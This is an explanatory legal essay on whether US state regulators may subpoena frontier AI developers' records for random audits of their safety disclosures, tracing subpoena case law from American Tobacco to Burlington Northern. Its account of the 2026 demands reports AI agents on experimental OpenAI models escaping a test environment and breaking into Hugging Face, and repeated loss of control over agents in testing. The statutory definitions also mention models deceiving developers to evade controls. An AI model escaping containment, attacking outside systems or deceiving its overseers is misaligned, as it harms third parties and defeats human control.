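# Random audits of AI developers' disclosures without prior suspicion: what US administrative-subpoena law allows

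## What AI developers report, and what an administrative subpoena is

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring these companies to describe their safety practices, partly on their websites and partly in filings with a state agency. An outsider cannot tell from such a description whether it is true. To check it, a regulator needs the records behind it, such as test logs, training records and internal risk assessments. American agencies usually get business records with an administrative subpoena, which is a written demand for documents or testimony. An agency can issue one without a judge, but only a court can enforce it.

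Regulators have mostly sent AI companies administrative subpoenas after something went wrong. It is less clear whether they may also send one when nothing has gone wrong, to a developer whose report they drew at random. The answer depends on subpoena law that is much older than computing.

### Self-reports and two ways to check them

A self-report is a statement that a developer makes about its own conduct and must file with a regulator or publish. For example, a developer might file a summary with California's Office of Emergency Services stating that it tested its newest internal model for hacking ability and judged the risk low.

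Now suppose the state picks one of the past year's filings by lot, draws this one and demands the test logs. This is a random audit, because chance selects the report and nobody has any prior sign that it is false. If the state instead demands the logs because an employee told it that the company never ran the tests, it is conducting a for-cause audit, which starts from an incident, a complaint or some other specific sign of a violation. The company, the logs and the cost of producing them are the same in both audits, and only the state's reason for demanding the logs differs.

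### What the three state laws require

The three statutes share most of their wording. Each applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This total, called the model's training compute, includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Large frontier developers, meaning those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties.

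Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The table follows the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, and in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

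| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, unless a later date appears below |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Public website | Public website | Public website, from January 1, 2028 |
| Transparency report with each new model | Public website | Public website | Public website |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months (large developers) | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
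| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Financial Services office, within 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement on owners, addresses and contacts (large developers) | None | Financial Services office, every two years | Emergency Management Agency, every year |
| Independent audit report (large developers) | None | None | Public website, Emergency Management Agency and attorney general, every year from January 1, 2028 |

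Illinois requires the disclosure statement in 2027 and the framework and audit in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The statute gives no separate date for transparency reports, quarterly summaries or incident notices, so on a plain reading those duties start when the act takes effect in 2027. A large developer's transparency report would then have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until a year later.

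Very little of what developers hand over is raw data. A transparency report gives details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a large developer also summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. "Catastrophic risk" is a statutory term for a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The quarterly summaries cover the same risk from models that the company uses internally. The public has no right to see these summaries because all three statutes exempt them from public-records requests.

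Auditing such a report would therefore mean comparing a summary with the assessment it condenses. The comparison has legal consequences because each statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. Each also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish if they keep the unredacted information for five years. That retention duty covers the redacted passages but does not mention the underlying test logs.

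Incident reports raise a harder problem, because the developer must first decide that it has had an incident. The statutory definition covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model, but only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in by an AI agent that injures nobody can fall outside the definition unless the deception clause applies. A regulator who read only the incident reports would not see the cases that a company had judged, rightly or wrongly, too minor to report.

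Illinois has added an annual audit that is neither random nor triggered by suspicion. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent verifier each year, meaning a private auditor with no financial interest in the company. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, while state officials receive a redacted report and do not see the evidence themselves.

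### Who files a compute figure

None of these three laws requires developers to report training compute in their frameworks, reports or disclosure statements. The figure of 10^26 operations appears only in the definition that decides whom the law covers. New York and Illinois might be able to add training compute without new legislation, since both let the agency require further information in the disclosure statement. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the threshold mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which imposed reporting duties for models of that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

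A developer far above the compute threshold concedes that the law covers it when it files a report, so its exact total hardly matters. Compute records matter most for a company near the threshold that files nothing, because its decision not to file rests on a count that only the company has made. An audit sample drawn from the filed reports would never include that company. When California's Department of Technology recommends its annual updates to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

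### How an administrative subpoena works

The word "subpoena", from the Latin for "under penalty", first meant a court's order to appear. In 1887 Congress gave a similar power to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that regulated railroads, and by 2012 federal law contained more than 300 such grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* (2012). State agencies get this power from state statutes, which follow much the same pattern.

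An agency has no subpoena power unless a legislature grants it by statute. The statute usually specifies the kinds of inquiry in which the agency may use subpoenas and how a court will enforce them. Some statutes also limit what the agency may do with the records it obtains.

Suppose such a statute covers the quarterly summary in the earlier example. The agency head, or an official with delegated power, signs a document that lists the records and sets a date for producing them. No judge reviews it first, and the agency generally does not need to suspect the recipient of anything. The company then has until that date to consult its lawyers, negotiate over scope and collect the files.

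If the company refuses, or sends only part of what the agency wants, the agency cannot send officers to take the files. It may be able to deny a license or permit in a related matter, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but in most instances it has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The company can answer that the demand violates the Constitution, goes beyond what the legislature allowed or fails the general standards that courts apply to subpoenas. A judge who rejects those objections orders the company to comply. Disobeying that order is contempt of court, for which the judge can impose fines that mount until the company complies. Until it disobeys such an order, a company that resists in good faith mostly risks legal fees and bad publicity.

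In a case outside frontier AI, Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes petitioned a court in October 2026 to make the gaming platform Roblox produce documents and data on children's safety. She said Roblox had answered her demands incompletely (Crowell & Moring, *State AG News*, 2026).

Mayes was enforcing civil investigative demands, which are similar to administrative subpoenas. Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, use them before filing any suit, and the recipient may have to answer written questions as well as produce documents. As with subpoenas, they are enforced through a court. An order for a special report goes further by requiring the company to write something new. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC require companies to file reports on their business and practices, and the FTC has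 used this power to study whole industries. An agency would use a subpoena or a civil investigative demand to get a developer's existing training logs, but it might prefer an order for a special report if it wants the developer to calculate and explain its training compute.

A judge issues a search warrant in advance, on probable cause, and officers may then enter, search and seize at a reasonable time of their choosing, by force if necessary. The target can contest the warrant only after the search. A company that receives a subpoena gathers its own records and can contest the demand before handing anything over. That difference is a large part of why the law requires so much less of an agency with a subpoena than of an officer with a warrant.

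### The demands of 2026

On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served a subpoena on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Lyn (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report for Anadolu Agency, lists advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and seniors, and model sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter users) among the topics. The subpoena was broad, but the concerns behind it were already on record. The coalition had written to OpenAI and its competitors to demand safeguards against harmful chatbot conversations, and in April Florida had opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in a mass shooting at Florida State University.

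California's demand had a narrower origin. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena on September 30. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), released the next day, ties the subpoena to incidents arising from OpenAI's operations and models. The department said in the release that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, but it announced no subpoena to a company without an incident.

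The FTC's inquiry fits this pattern less well. Reuters, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026), reported that an official had confirmed an industry-wide probe. Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026), reported that the probe was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it. An industry-wide inquiry comes closer to checking companies without prior suspicion than anything the states did, but it is not a random audit because it does not select companies by chance.

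The most prominent actions after that were lawsuits. Eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI on October 14 over ChatGPT's design and marketing, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Bonta sued too, on November 16. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, both far older than SB 53, but not SB 53.

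The suit also gives the state's account of how OpenAI responded to a for-cause demand. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that, by its own count, it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta alleges that when the state asked for the records, it got "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted correspondence, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI disputes this account, and no court has tested either side's version. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep engaging constructively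 with the attorney general.

Bonta could cite a hacked company as a reason for his questions. Could he, or a regulator in New York or Illinois, send the same questions to a developer that has had no incident, only because its latest filing was randomly selected?

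## Why an agency needs no suspicion to demand business records

Under federal law and in California, an agency could probably demand an AI developer's records for a random audit, because a company cannot defeat an administrative subpoena merely by pointing out that nobody suspects it of anything. New York's courts require an agency to show some factual basis first. The federal rule took forty years to form, and the Supreme Court started from nearly the opposite position.

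### American Tobacco and the "fishing expedition"

In August 1921 the Senate passed a resolution directing the FTC to investigate the tobacco trade. The Commission also had complaints that manufacturers were controlling dealers' resale prices. It demanded every letter and telegram that the American Tobacco Company had exchanged with its wholesale customers that year. It demanded the same from another manufacturer, P. Lorillard, plus correspondence with salesmen and trade associations. The Commission claimed an unlimited right to go through the companies' papers for signs of unfair competition.

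The Supreme Court sided with the companies in *FTC v. American Tobacco Co.* (1924). Justice Holmes wrote that nobody who respected the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, would readily believe that Congress had authorized "fishing expeditions into private papers" on the chance of finding a crime. The holding was narrower than this now-famous phrase suggests. Congress had given the FTC access to "documentary evidence", which Holmes read as covering only papers that are evidence of something. The Commission therefore had to give some ground for thinking that the papers it wanted were relevant. This reading let Holmes avoid deciding whether Congress could constitutionally grant a wider power. He would not assume that Congress had tried to grant one without "the most explicit language".

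The FTC's demand would have failed even if the agency had suspected wrongdoing. Holmes wrote that the same principles would apply even if the Commission had started from substantial evidence under oath. He objected to the demand for a whole year's correspondence, relevant or not. A regulator that picks one quarterly summary at random and asks for the test logs behind it has a stronger case, because those logs clearly relate to a particular statement.

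Other decisions of the period came closer to requiring suspicion. In *Harriman v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1908), Holmes confined the railroad regulator's power to compel testimony to investigations of specific breaches of the law. In *Jones v. SEC* (1936), the Court compared an investigation without specified grounds to a search warrant without specific facts. Campbell (1996), in *Revoking the "Fishing License"*, argues that *American Tobacco* and *Jones* left agencies able to react to violations but not to look for them, because often only the regulated company had the information that would reveal a violation.

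### Evidence first, coverage later

The Court's attitude had changed by 1943, when it decided a case about the shoe manufacturer Endicott Johnson. The company had won several government contracts for boots and shoes, and the federal Walsh-Healey Act required such contractors to pay minimum wages. Endicott Johnson willingly opened its records for the plants named in the contracts. Labor Secretary Frances Perkins charged that it had also underpaid workers at its separate tanneries and its heel and carton factories, and she subpoenaed their payrolls. The district court declined to enforce the subpoena until it had decided for itself whether the Act covered those plants.

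In *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the district court should not decide whether the Walsh-Healey Act covered the plants whose payroll records the Secretary of Labor had subpoenaed. Congress had assigned that decision to the Secretary, and she could not make it without the evidence. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a court must order production unless the evidence is "plainly incompetent or irrelevant to any lawful purpose" of the agency.

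The subpoena in *Endicott Johnson* was still for cause, since the Secretary had investigated and filed charges before she issued it. The statute also applied only to companies that had chosen to sell to the government. The case is relevant here because the Court let the agency decide first whether the statute covered the company's operations. A developer whose largest training run came close to 10^26 operations might respond to a subpoena by saying that the run fell short of that threshold, so the law does not apply. If the legislature has left that question to the agency in the first instance, a court following *Endicott Johnson* would order the developer to produce its compute records and let the agency calculate the total.

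Justice Frank Murphy dissented because he thought this gave agencies too much power. He argued that an agency should first show probable cause that its statute covered the company, and that a judge should examine the demand more closely when it would be long and burdensome. Otherwise, he warned, well-meaning but overzealous officials could turn subpoenas into instruments of oppression.

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court took up the constitutional question that Holmes had avoided. The federal official in charge of wage and hour law had subpoenaed two newspaper publishers for payroll and time records and papers showing how much of their business crossed state lines. The publishers objected that he had filed no charge against them and was fishing for evidence to support one. Justice Wiley Rutledge agreed that this was the subpoenas' purpose and found nothing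 wrong with it.

Rutledge based his reasoning on the difference between a search and an order to produce documents. No officer had entered the publishers' offices or seized anything. He held that a court satisfies any equivalent of a warrant's probable-cause requirement when it finds that Congress authorized the investigation and had the power to do so, and that the documents are relevant. The agency needs no pending charge or complaint. Rutledge explained *American Tobacco* as a case about breadth, and italicized Holmes's words "relevant or irrelevant" to make the point.

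One of the publishers sent an average of 278 of its more than 23,000 daily copies outside New Jersey and denied that federal law covered it. The Court enforced the subpoena anyway and said the official did not have to prove coverage first.

Both subpoenas cited complaints of violations, so neither was entirely without suspicion. A footnote in the Court's opinion comes closer to a random audit. The official had asked Congress for enough money to inspect every plant routinely. The House Appropriations Committee thought this too expensive and recommended funding "spot inspections" of 25 percent of plants, together with inspections of every plant that had drawn a complaint. Congress passed the smaller sum. The Court cited this history to show that Congress had not meant to take away the official's investigative powers. It raised no objection to inspecting plants about which nobody had complained,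 though it was not ruling on spot inspections or on how the official should choose the plants.

### Morton Salt: checking a company's own report

*Morton Salt* is factually the closest of these cases to an audit of a self-report. The FTC had ordered Morton Salt, International Salt, eighteen other producers and their trade association to stop certain practices in pricing, producing and marketing salt. A federal appeals court upheld the order with changes and told the companies to report within ninety days on how they were complying. They filed their reports, the Commission accepted them, and nothing more happened for over four years.

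In September 1947, the Commission told the companies to report again in much greater detail, with a complete statement of each producer's prices and terms of sale and the price lists and freight-rate books it had used since January 1944. The trade association and some producers answered satisfactorily. Morton and International replied in general terms that they were complying as they had previously reported, but declined to supply the details. The government sued for an order compelling the reports and for $100 a day from each company until it filed.

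The Commission had no evidence that either company had gone back to its old practices. The Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) that the Commission had "at most a suspicion, or let us say a curiosity" about whether the reform had lasted. The companies called the demand a fishing expedition. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that it was one and still ruled for the Commission.

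Justice Jackson, again writing for the Court, began with the difference between courts and agencies. If the Commission had asked the appeals court to order further reports, that court could properly have required some evidence of a probable violation. Courts decide disputes between parties and have no staff for finding violations. Congress created agencies partly to find violations and to determine when, and against whom, to bring a case. Jackson thought earlier judges were wrong to reason that because courts could not demand information just to look for violations, agencies could not either.

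He compared an agency instead with a grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates possible crimes and decides whether to bring charges. A grand jury can investigate because it suspects that the law is being violated, or "even just because it wants assurance that it ..." An agency with similar duties, he wrote, may also take steps to find out whether a violation is probable. Otherwise, the Commission would have to trust the companies to obey the decree until it happened to receive evidence of a breach.

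The companies also relied on the Fourth Amendment. The Court answered that even if nothing more than "official curiosity" lay behind the demand, law-enforcement agencies have a legitimate right to satisfy themselves that corporations are obeying the law. It also said that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals. Under the test it set out, which courts still use, a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. These are the authority, burden and relevance tests, and in later cases the burden test also covers breadth and cost. None of these tests requires the agency to justify its choice of company.

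If the state accepted an AI developer's quarterly summary and asked for the details some months later, *Morton Salt* would prevent the developer from refusing on the ground that the state had no reason to doubt the summary.

A developer's lawyers would point out that the salt companies had already broken the law, while a company drawn by lot might have a spotless record. That difference is real, but it probably would not change the result. The constitutional part of the opinion does not depend on past guilt, although it is natural to watch a proven violator more closely and the Court did mention the Commission's continuing duty toward companies "whose guilt is once established". In that part, the Court spoke of corporations in general, and a grand jury can investigate without a previous offense. The reporting power the FTC used also extended, with some exceptions, to any corporation engaged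 in commerce.

Another gap in the decision is more useful to a developer. *Morton Salt* settled that an agency may demand records without suspicion, but left open how much it may demand. Morton and International argued only that the Commission had no power to make the demand. They never complained to the Commission that it was asking for too much, so the Court did not consider whether the demand was too heavy for them. It expected a company with that complaint to raise it with the agency first and offer evidence of the cost.

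In the same case, the Court rejected an objection that any new audit program would face. The companies argued that the FTC had never before used its reporting power in this way. The Court replied that long disuse may be a reason to look closely at whether a power exists, but that an agency does not lose a power Congress gave it by not using it.

### Powell and the tax return

A tax return is a familiar kind of self-report, and a dispute in 1963 tested how far the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could go in checking one. The agency summoned Max Powell, president of the William Penn Laundry, to produce records behind the company's 1958 and 1959 returns. It had already examined those returns once. The three-year period for assessing more tax had run out, so the IRS could collect more only if it found fraud. Powell asked what grounds it had for suspecting fraud, and the agent would not tell him.

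In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the IRS did not need probable cause to examine a taxpayer's records. The district court had given the agent one hour with the records, and the court of appeals had refused even that because the IRS had not shown facts that would make a reasonable person suspect fraud. The Supreme Court reversed. The tax code authorized the IRS to examine records for the purpose of "ascertaining the correctness of any return", and Justice John Marshall Harlan would not add a probable-cause requirement because it could force the agency to litigate the question it was trying to investigate. He cited *Oklahoma Press* and *Morton Salt* as rejecting the same requirement for other agencies.

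The IRS must instead show four things:

- The investigation has a legitimate purpose.
- The inquiry may be relevant to that purpose.
- The IRS does not already have the information.
- The IRS has followed the administrative steps that the tax code requires.

The taxpayer can still object that the agency is abusing the court's process, for instance by using the summons to harass him, but he has to prove it.

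*Powell* interprets the tax code, so strictly it does not decide what the Constitution permits. The case also involved some suspicion, since the agent had sworn that he had reason to suspect inflated expenses, although he never said why. Justice William O. Douglas, writing for three dissenters on the nine-member Court, argued that once the normal period had closed, a district court should satisfy itself that the IRS was not acting capriciously in reopening the return. His objection concerned old returns, so it would not apply to a state auditing last quarter's AI filings.

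According to Campbell, a later decision extended the *Powell* test to administrative subpoenas generally. An AI audit would easily meet the condition that the government not already have the information it demands, since the state has only the summary.

An agency that needs no suspicion still has to explain why it wants the records. *Federal Agency Investigations* (Cooper, 1961) describes a Michigan seminar that set out to read every reported subpoena-enforcement case from the previous twelve years. Judges usually enforced a subpoena if the agency filed a sworn statement explaining why it believed the records would help its inquiry. They were much less receptive to agencies that offered no explanation, and Cooper found that they resented being treated as rubber stamps. A regulator conducting a random audit should tell the court which statute it is enforcing, how it selected the report and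 what each category of records would verify.

### Where some suspicion is still necessary

Congress now requires suspicion for one kind of tax summons. In *United States v. Bisceglia* (1975), the Supreme Court let the IRS summon a bank's records to identify whoever had deposited $40,000 in badly worn $100 bills. Congress responded the following year with section 7609(f) of the tax code. As the Justice Department (1984) explained in a brief, *Powell*'s conditions govern ordinary summonses, but section 7609(f) applies when the IRS seeks information about unidentified taxpayers from a third party. Before issuing such a summons, the IRS must show a judge that the investigation concerns a particular person or an identifiable group, that there is a reasonable basis for believing that person or group may have broken the tax laws, and that it cannot readily get the information elsewhere. Since 2019,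 it has also had to tailor the request narrowly.

This provision binds only the IRS, and it would not help a developer questioned about its own filing. The nearest equivalent in AI regulation would be a demand that a cloud-computing company list any customers whose training runs might have passed 10^26 operations. The list could reveal developers that had failed to file required reports, but it would also expose many customers who had done nothing wrong. A legislature that wanted to allow such demands could borrow the safeguards in section 7609(f).

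Some federal appeals courts have applied a stricter test when an agency wants an individual's private financial records. After hundreds of savings and loan institutions failed in the 1980s, regulators routinely subpoenaed the personal finances of former directors and officers, sometimes to find out whether they had enough money to be worth suing. Campbell describes the resistance to these subpoenas. In *RTC v. Walde* (1994), the District of Columbia Circuit allowed a subpoena meant to assess a person's wealth only if the agency had an "articulable suspicion" that the person was liable. In *CFTC v. Collins* (1993), the Seventh Circuit weighed the privacy of a trader's tax returns against the needs of law enforcement and refused to make him produce them.

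*In re Sealed Case* (1994), also from the District of Columbia Circuit, is particularly relevant to suspicionless audits because a banking regulator tried to justify its demand for personal financial records partly by the prospect of finding wrongdoing it did not yet know about. The court held that this purpose was too vague for it to judge whether the records were relevant. In *In re McVane* (1995), the Second Circuit applied stricter scrutiny to demands for the records of bank directors' relatives, whose only connection with the investigation was a family tie.

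Campbell argues that these courts were wrong because a subpoena is not a search, whoever receives it, and existing protections were enough. Even if the courts were right, their decisions would give an AI company little protection, because those decisions concern people's private finances and a developer's test logs are corporate records. The decisions would matter if an auditor asked for an engineer's bank statements, or perhaps for messages on her own phone.

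New York's rule is a bigger obstacle because it protects companies too. In *Myerson v. Lentini Bros. Moving & Storage Co.* (1973), New York City's consumer-affairs commissioner had subpoenaed a moving company. The state's highest court required an agency to show its authority, the relevance of the records and some factual basis for its investigation. The court applied this requirement to a medical board in *Levin v. Murawski* (1983) and to the state attorney general in *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988). A state appeals court applied it to the attorney general again in 2017, in *Evergreen Association v. Schneiderman*.

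New York courts presume that the attorney general acts in good faith, and the factual basis for a subpoena can fall far short of probable cause. A single credible tip from an employee about missing tests might well be enough. But a lottery draw is not evidence that a particular report is false, so a random audit could fail even this low threshold. The state might reply that a statute ordering random audits is itself a sufficient basis, since the legislature would already have decided that the reports need checking. No court can have ruled on that argument under the RAISE Act, which doesn't take effect until January 2027. Until one does, a subpoena based on a random draw is riskier in New York than in California.

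California's Supreme Court adopted the federal approach in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), a case about subpoenas in a state antitrust investigation. It repeated the comparison with a grand jury, including the remark that an agency may investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law, and adopted *Morton Salt*'s three requirements almost word for word. The court relied on *Brovelli* in *Arnett v. Dal Cielo* (1996), when it upheld the state medical board's power to subpoena a hospital's peer-review records. A California agency with the necessary statutory authority could therefore demand the records behind a randomly chosen report without first finding something wrong with it.

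### Whether Carpenter changed the rule

The most serious recent challenge to the federal rule came from a criminal case, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had used a court order that required less than probable cause to get 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone from his wireless carrier. Five justices held that the investigators needed a warrant. The law firm ZwillGen, in its summary, took the majority to mean that the government cannot subpoena a third party for records that the Fourth Amendment protects.

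Justice Samuel Alito (2018), dissenting in *Carpenter v. United States*, accused the majority of ignoring the basic distinction between a search and an order to produce documents, on which *Oklahoma Press* depends. In a passage that publicdefenders.us quotes, he asked whether every grand jury subpoena for documents must now rest on probable cause. If so, suspicionless administrative subpoenas would be in doubt too, because the Court in *Morton Salt* justified them by comparing agencies with grand juries.

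Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Court, answered that nearly all of Alito's examples involved either weaker privacy interests or a corporation's own books, and that the government could still use subpoenas in the great majority of investigations. Marty Lederman called the Court's subpoena analysis groundbreaking and thought it might transform practice across the country, but Orin Kerr (2018) rejected that reading.

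Kerr's argument looks stronger for corporate records, because a developer's training records and test logs are the company's own books, the category Roberts set apart. The Court returned to state subpoenas in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin*, argued in December 2025, but the question there was when a recipient may take its objections to federal court, not whether the state needs suspicion.

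*Carpenter* could matter more for users' conversations with a chatbot. A developer's logs may include months of one person's private conversations, and that person may have a constitutional interest in them even though the company holds the logs. A state that subpoenaed those conversations would invite the objection that it needed a warrant. An audit of safety tests on an internal model could usually leave user conversations out.

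## The authority test: when an agency may audit compliance

A developer whose report is selected at random can argue that the legislature never gave the official who signed the demand the power to run that kind of audit. This is a better argument than the absence of suspicion. A railroad won on this ground in 1993, and five trucking companies did in 2001. In both cases, another federal office could lawfully have done the checking.

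Both cases involved an inspector general, a federal agency official who looks for fraud, waste and mismanagement in the agency's own programs. According to a Department of Justice report to Congress, the Inspector General Act of 1978 is the most significant single source of administrative subpoena power. The Act gives inspectors general broad power to demand records but limited duties, and companies have argued that those duties don't include routine compliance audits.

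A judge applying the authority test asks whether the statute the agency cites gives this official subpoena power and allows an audit for this purpose. Suppose a state law requires one office to collect developers' quarterly summaries but lets only the attorney general investigate false statements in them. If the collecting office subpoenaed the test logs behind a summary, it would probably lose, however good its reasons.

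The judge also checks whether the agency took any steps the statute requires before it demands records. The tax code lets the IRS inspect a taxpayer's books only once for each tax year, unless it decides after investigating that another inspection is necessary and tells the taxpayer so in writing. If the IRS skips that notice, a court can refuse to enforce the summons even though the IRS has the power to examine the return.

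Bad behavior by an auditor is a weaker objection. In *Inspector General v. St. Nicholas Apartments* (1996), a housing project's owner told the U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois that a federal auditor had made suggestive remarks to employees and threatened them with criminal charges. Judge Richard Mills called the alleged conduct deplorable but enforced the subpoenas because they did not result from it. He contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a Securities and Exchange Commission employee had obtained a company's documents by deceit and the agency had then based its subpoena on them.

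### The railroad audits

The Railroad Retirement Board, a federal agency, pays retirement, unemployment and sickness benefits to railroad workers. Railroads fund the benefits through taxes and contributions based partly on payroll figures they report themselves. The Board had the power to audit the reports behind its unemployment fund, but by the late 1980s it had never done so. It only compared the figures railroads sent it with those they gave the IRS.

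The Board's inspector general thought this check was too weak. In September 1988 he began auditing railroads himself and found every company in the first group had misreported pay and underpaid. In March 1990 he told Burlington Northern he would audit it too. He never suggested he had reason to suspect the company of fraud. In his letter, he said it was important for each railroad to know the others were paying their share.

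Burlington Northern refused, and the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general subpoenaed its payroll records. The company won in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi (*Burlington Northern Railroad Co. v. Office of Inspector General, Railroad Retirement Board*, 1993). Judge Carolyn King wrote that an inspector general may not conduct regulatory compliance audits as part of a long-term, continuing plan. By "regulatory compliance audits" she meant those that belong most naturally to the agency itself.

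She gave two main reasons. An inspector general who took over the Board's enforcement work could no longer judge that work independently, leaving nobody to "watch the watchdog". Congress had also forbidden agency heads to transfer "program operating responsibilities" to inspectors general, which suggested that it did not want them running programs.

The inspector general lost largely because of what he had said about his purpose. Two weeks after notifying Burlington Northern, he told a House subcommittee that his plan covered the 18 largest railroads and that he hoped to audit each every five or six years. He also recommended that his office collect the taxes itself. When the company challenged his authority, he consulted the Department of Justice, which told him the audit would be lawful as oversight of the Board. He then began calling it a "spot check" of the Board's comparison method,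 but he still wrote that he wanted to find out whether railroads had paid their taxes. The trial judge did not believe the new explanation, and the Fifth Circuit accepted that finding.

A regulator planning random audits should decide their purpose before it sends the first letter, because a court may compare that letter with what the agency's lawyers say later.

The Fifth Circuit described its ruling as narrow. The Board itself clearly had authority to conduct regularly scheduled audits. The inspector general might have been able to audit some railroads to test whether the Board's method worked, or to pursue a company he suspected of fraud. Suspicion can therefore matter under the authority test even though the Constitution does not require it. A sign of fraud is good evidence that an audit is part of an official's job when his statute is limited to fraud, but an agency with a general duty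 to ensure compliance does not need that evidence.

### Six wool and mohair producers

Four years later, the same court enforced an inspector general's subpoenas in a case about wool and mohair subsidies. Congress had capped each person's payments at $200,000 for 1991 and at lower amounts for the next two years. The Consolidated Farm Service Agency, part of the Department of Agriculture, decided who counted as a separate person. The department's inspector general wanted to know whether the agency was catching producers who evaded the cap.

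He picked six producers for the audit who had received more than $200,000 in 1989 and 1990, before the cap, or who were new and had received more than $50,000 in 1991. The selection was not random. David Winters had received about $425,000 for 1989 and $596,000 for 1990. Once the cap took effect, he formed a partnership with his wife and two children, and the agency treated them as four people. Together they received between $670,000 and $756,000 in each of the next three years.

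The family handed over documents for several months. The inspector general found differences between how they ran the ranch and what they had told the agency. He reported this to the agency, which opened its own review. The family then said they would cooperate only with the agency, so the inspector general issued subpoenas in February 1995.

In *Winters Ranch Partnership v. Viadero* (1997), the Fifth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had refused to enforce an inspector general's subpoenas because he thought the inspector general was doing the agency's compliance work. Judge James Dennis found it hard to see how an inspector general could evaluate the agency's checks without repeating some of them in a sample of cases. He wrote that although the Inspector General Act stops an agency from handing over its responsibilities to an inspector general, it does not stop an inspector general from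 copying the agency's methods.

Dennis distinguished *Burlington Northern* on its facts. The railroad audits were continuing, covered substantially all the major railroads, and filled a gap the Board had left. The Agriculture inspector general examined six producers over three marketing years, which Dennis called a "spot check", and the agency kept doing its own reviews.

*Winters Ranch* supports auditing a sample of self-reports, but it is weaker authority for a random audit of an AI developer. The inspector general targeted his sample at producers with a motive to evade the cap, and by the time he issued the subpoenas, he also had evidence against this family. The court did not rely on that evidence to find that he had authority, but the judges would have known about it. The court also emphasized an inspector general's power over people who receive federal funds, as the family had. An AI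 developer that files a safety report because a law requires it has not asked for federal funds.

### How far the railroad ruling reaches

Other courts have been cautious about *Burlington Northern*. The Eleventh Circuit's *Inspector General of the United States Department of Agriculture v. Glenn* (1997) concerned disaster payments to farmers in Mitchell County, Georgia. The inspector general had started with a hotline complaint and identified $1.3 million in questionable payments. The farmers relied on *Burlington Northern*, but the court said that a specific allegation of fraud made their case different. It therefore did not need to decide whether *Burlington Northern* was right, and it declined to adopt it.

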